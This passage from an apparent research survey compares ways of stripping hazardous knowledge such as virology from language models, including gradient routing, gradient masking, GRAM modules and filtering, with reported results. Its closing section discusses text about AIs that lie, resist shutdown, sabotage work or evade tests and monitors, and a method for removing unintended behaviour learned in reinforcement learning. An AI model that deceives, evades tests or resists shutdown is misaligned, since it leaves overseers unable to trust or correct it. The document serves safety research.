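To remove a subject, Cloud and colleagues add units to some layers before training, then let hazardous text change mainly those units during training. Afterwards they delete the units and briefly fine-tune the model on harmless text to repair the damage.

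This method has an advantage over filtering because it can also work on text that the developer hasn't labelled. Related knowledge tends to collect in the same place. In one model, Cloud and colleagues routed only predictions of the word "California" to one dimension of the activations. Other words, including "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", also became associated with that dimension.

They call this absorption. Once the reserved units hold useful features, they help predict related unlabelled text. This reduces the prediction error on that text, which weakens the training signal for the rest of the network to learn the same features.

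In a test with children's stories, researchers tried to remove a model's knowledge of stories that mentioned forests or trees. When some of those stories lacked labels, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained the model on 64 forest or tree stories. When all of them had labels, filtering resisted retraining better. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the harm grew as the researchers routed more text.

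They also trained a model with 700 million weights and routed 20 words or word fragments related to virology to reserved units. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text and by 1.69 on hazardous biology papers, so the effect was far from limited to virology. After repair on web text and retraining on two of the papers, which is a very weak test of relearning, the loss remained 0.03 higher on web text and 0.18 higher on biology.

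### Selective gradient masking

In the original method, hazardous text can still change the weights that read from a blocked unit. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, close this gap by masking the gradients of the weights themselves. In each layer, they reserve one of 32 attention heads, which move information between words, and a small share of the other units. They then treat three kinds of text differently:

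| Text | Forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the hazardous subject | Uses all weights | Reserved weights only |
| Confidently labelled as something else | Sets reserved weights to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Uses all weights | All weights |

Through the training described in the middle row, the rest of the network learns to work without the reserved weights, so it needs no repair when the developer sets them to zero. Absorption handles hazardous text that ends up in the last row.

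Shilov and colleagues measured how well it does so by training a small model on English and Spanish stories, with the aim of removing its knowledge of Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens.

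In a more realistic test, they trained models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed biology. One filter removed only biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well, so a high figure for biology means successful removal:

| Subject | Biology filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
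|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The negative figures arise because the filtered models were trained on more general text with the computation that filtering saved. Gradient masking removed the most knowledge of biology and kept more of the neighbouring sciences than the strict filter did, but it made the model slightly worse at everything else.

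The masked model needed 92 million biology tokens to return to the unfiltered model's loss, the same as the strictly filtered model. The model trained with the biology filter needed 85 million, and the RMU model needed 13 million. The masked model recovered slowly partly because it was weaker in general. When matched with filtered models on general knowledge, it recovered about as fast as the one with the biology filter.

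The method could in principle yield two models from one training run, a full version with the reserved weights for approved users and a reduced version without them. But in the standard setup, the full version was poor at biology too, with a figure of 85%, because too few weights could learn from biology text. When Shilov and colleagues reserved more units and let biology text change some shared weights, the full version's figure fell to 30% and the reduced version's was 88%. This gave approved users a much better model but made the removal somewhat weaker.

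### One model with several modules

Roland and colleagues designed their own method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules or GRAM, to serve many groups of users. Each layer has a large core and one small module per withheld subject. If E₁ is the core and E₂ to E₅ are the modules, the layer's output is

m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m₅E₅(h)

where h is the input, m₁ is always 1, and every other m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Training the 800-million-weight model then worked as follows:

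1. On virology text, the core and the virology module were both on. The module always learned from the text, and the shared weights learned from a random half of the batches.
2. On general text, the shared weights always learned. In a fifth of the batches a random module was on too, so the core got used to working with or without one.
3. After training, the researchers switched on the modules that a user was allowed to have and removed the rest.

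GRAM kept and removed subjects about as well as separately filtered models did, and it needed one training run instead of five. Its four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations. Unlike the adapters, they worked well together, even though they were never all switched on at once during training. However, GRAM sampled each specialised corpus three or four times as often as it would have in proportion to its size, which may have helped it on the subjects it kept.

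GRAM's clearest advantage came when only half the text had labels. The compute ratio on subjects meant to be withheld was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering or adapters, which both had to treat unlabelled virology as general text.

Across models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and both methods removed more knowledge of the withheld subjects as models grew. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion weights. They tested relearning with only about half a million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million. They don't know whether post-training would blur the separation between modules. Alex Cloud is an author of all three studies, so the evidence for these methods doesn't yet come from independent groups.

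A developer might be able to add this separation to a finished model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts. Hazardous text trains only certain removable experts. The router can't send tokens from general text to those experts, so the other experts learn to process it without them and should gradually lose their own hazardous knowledge. The method keeps attention and other shared layers frozen, so anything hazardous that those layers learned in pretraining could remain after the removable experts are gone.

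### What developers say about their own filtering

Leading developers say they filter training data but seldom say what they remove. OpenAI was unusually specific in its model card for an open-weights model, which describes filtering harmful content from pretraining, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the effect.

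The 2026 documents are similar:

- **GPT-5.6.** OpenAI describes "rigorous filtering" to reduce risks and safety classifiers for harmful or sensitive content, and gives sexual content involving minors as an example.
- **GPT-6 Astra.** OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) places safety filtering before training and doesn't mention biology or weapons. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company improved the model's alignment partly by changing the composition of its pretraining data, but the overview doesn't say whether that meant adding or removing text about AI.
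- **Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.** In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for these models, the company reports filtering data "throughout the training process", which would include stages after pretraining.

Chen and colleagues don't say whether Anthropic used their weapons filter in a released model. For future work, they propose filtering research papers about AI misbehaviour. None of these statements describes withholding a subject early in training and restoring it later.

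Anthropic uses controls outside the weights to give approved users broader access. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable, the public version, has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for versions 5.1 describes the same arrangement. One safeguard is a classifier that detects restricted biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it to allow more harmless work. A classifier is far easier to adjust than a pretraining corpus, but the knowledge remains in the weights, so this method can't protect a model that anyone can download.

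### A biology model whose users need virology

Suppose a developer wants to publish a language model that helps with most of biology, but wants only approved vaccine researchers to get help with virology. Adding virology data late in training, with warnings, would still give everyone that knowledge. The developer therefore has to publish a model whose training data was filtered to remove virology, or one whose virology module has been deleted, and give the researchers a private version that includes virology.

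If researchers mostly ask about particular papers, the developer can start with the prompt, since it requires no training and little is lost if it fails. If they need the model to suggest connections they haven't thought of, they will probably need a version that has learned the field.

For that version, the developer shouldn't assume that a short round of fine-tuning is enough, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models didn't catch up. But the developer can do more than they did, because it has all the documents it removed. It can return to the end of pretraining and run a full midtraining stage with varied rewrites and practice questions. Modules become more attractive if several groups need different subjects or the labels are unreliable, though a developer would first have to test them with post-training.

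The choice is simpler for a protein model that reads only amino-acid sequences, because it can't learn virology from a paper in its prompt. But Maiwald and colleagues showed that fine-tuning takes little compute to restore the performance lost to filtering. A separate fine-tuned version would therefore serve approved users well, although filtering the public version gives only weak protection.

### Text about misbehaving AIs

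Developers worry that a model trained on text about AIs that lie or resist shutdown will behave that way itself. Removing the text may also remove examples of what to avoid, and in Tice and colleagues' experiments, removal helped base models less than adding positive documents did.

A filtered model also couldn't learn to avoid deception and power-seeking by reacting to unfamiliar words, as Rathi and Radford's models seem to have reacted to medical terms. Like toxicity, these behaviours involve ordinary words, such as "hide" and "control", which no filter could remove.

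Holding the text back until late in training looks like the riskiest choice, given how Tice and colleagues' models responded to late negative documents. A developer who wants to train on such text would be safer including it from early on, with comments explaining what the AI did wrong, and keeping positive documents in the mix until the end.

Chen and colleagues' proposal covers two kinds of document that may need different treatment. Some papers describe effective ways for an AI to sabotage work or evade tests. This specialised knowledge appears in few places, so filtering it out could make a model less able to do these things. Other documents encourage misbehaviour and affect the model's inclinations more than its abilities. A developer could filter out the technical papers and keep novels and public debate about AI. Nobody appears to have tested this approach.

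The approved users here would be safety researchers, who might want a model that can spot another AI's attempts to evade a test. They could put the technical papers in a filtered model's prompt or fine-tune a separate copy to act as a monitor. An ordinary assistant with web access could also come across the papers, so its good behaviour can't depend on never reading them.

Putting all text about bad AIs in a removable module would have the same drawback as filtering, because deleting the module would also delete what the model learned from those examples. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) instead applies routing to the model's own behaviour. During reinforcement learning, the model has two adapters, one to keep and one to discard. When a detector catches unintended behaviour, only the adapter to be discarded is updated, at double strength to make up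 for the blocked update to the other. The developer can then remove habits the model picked up during this training without removing what it has read about misbehaving AIs. As with the other routing methods, the result depends on how much of the unintended behaviour the detector catches and how much of the undetected behaviour the discarded adapter absorbs.
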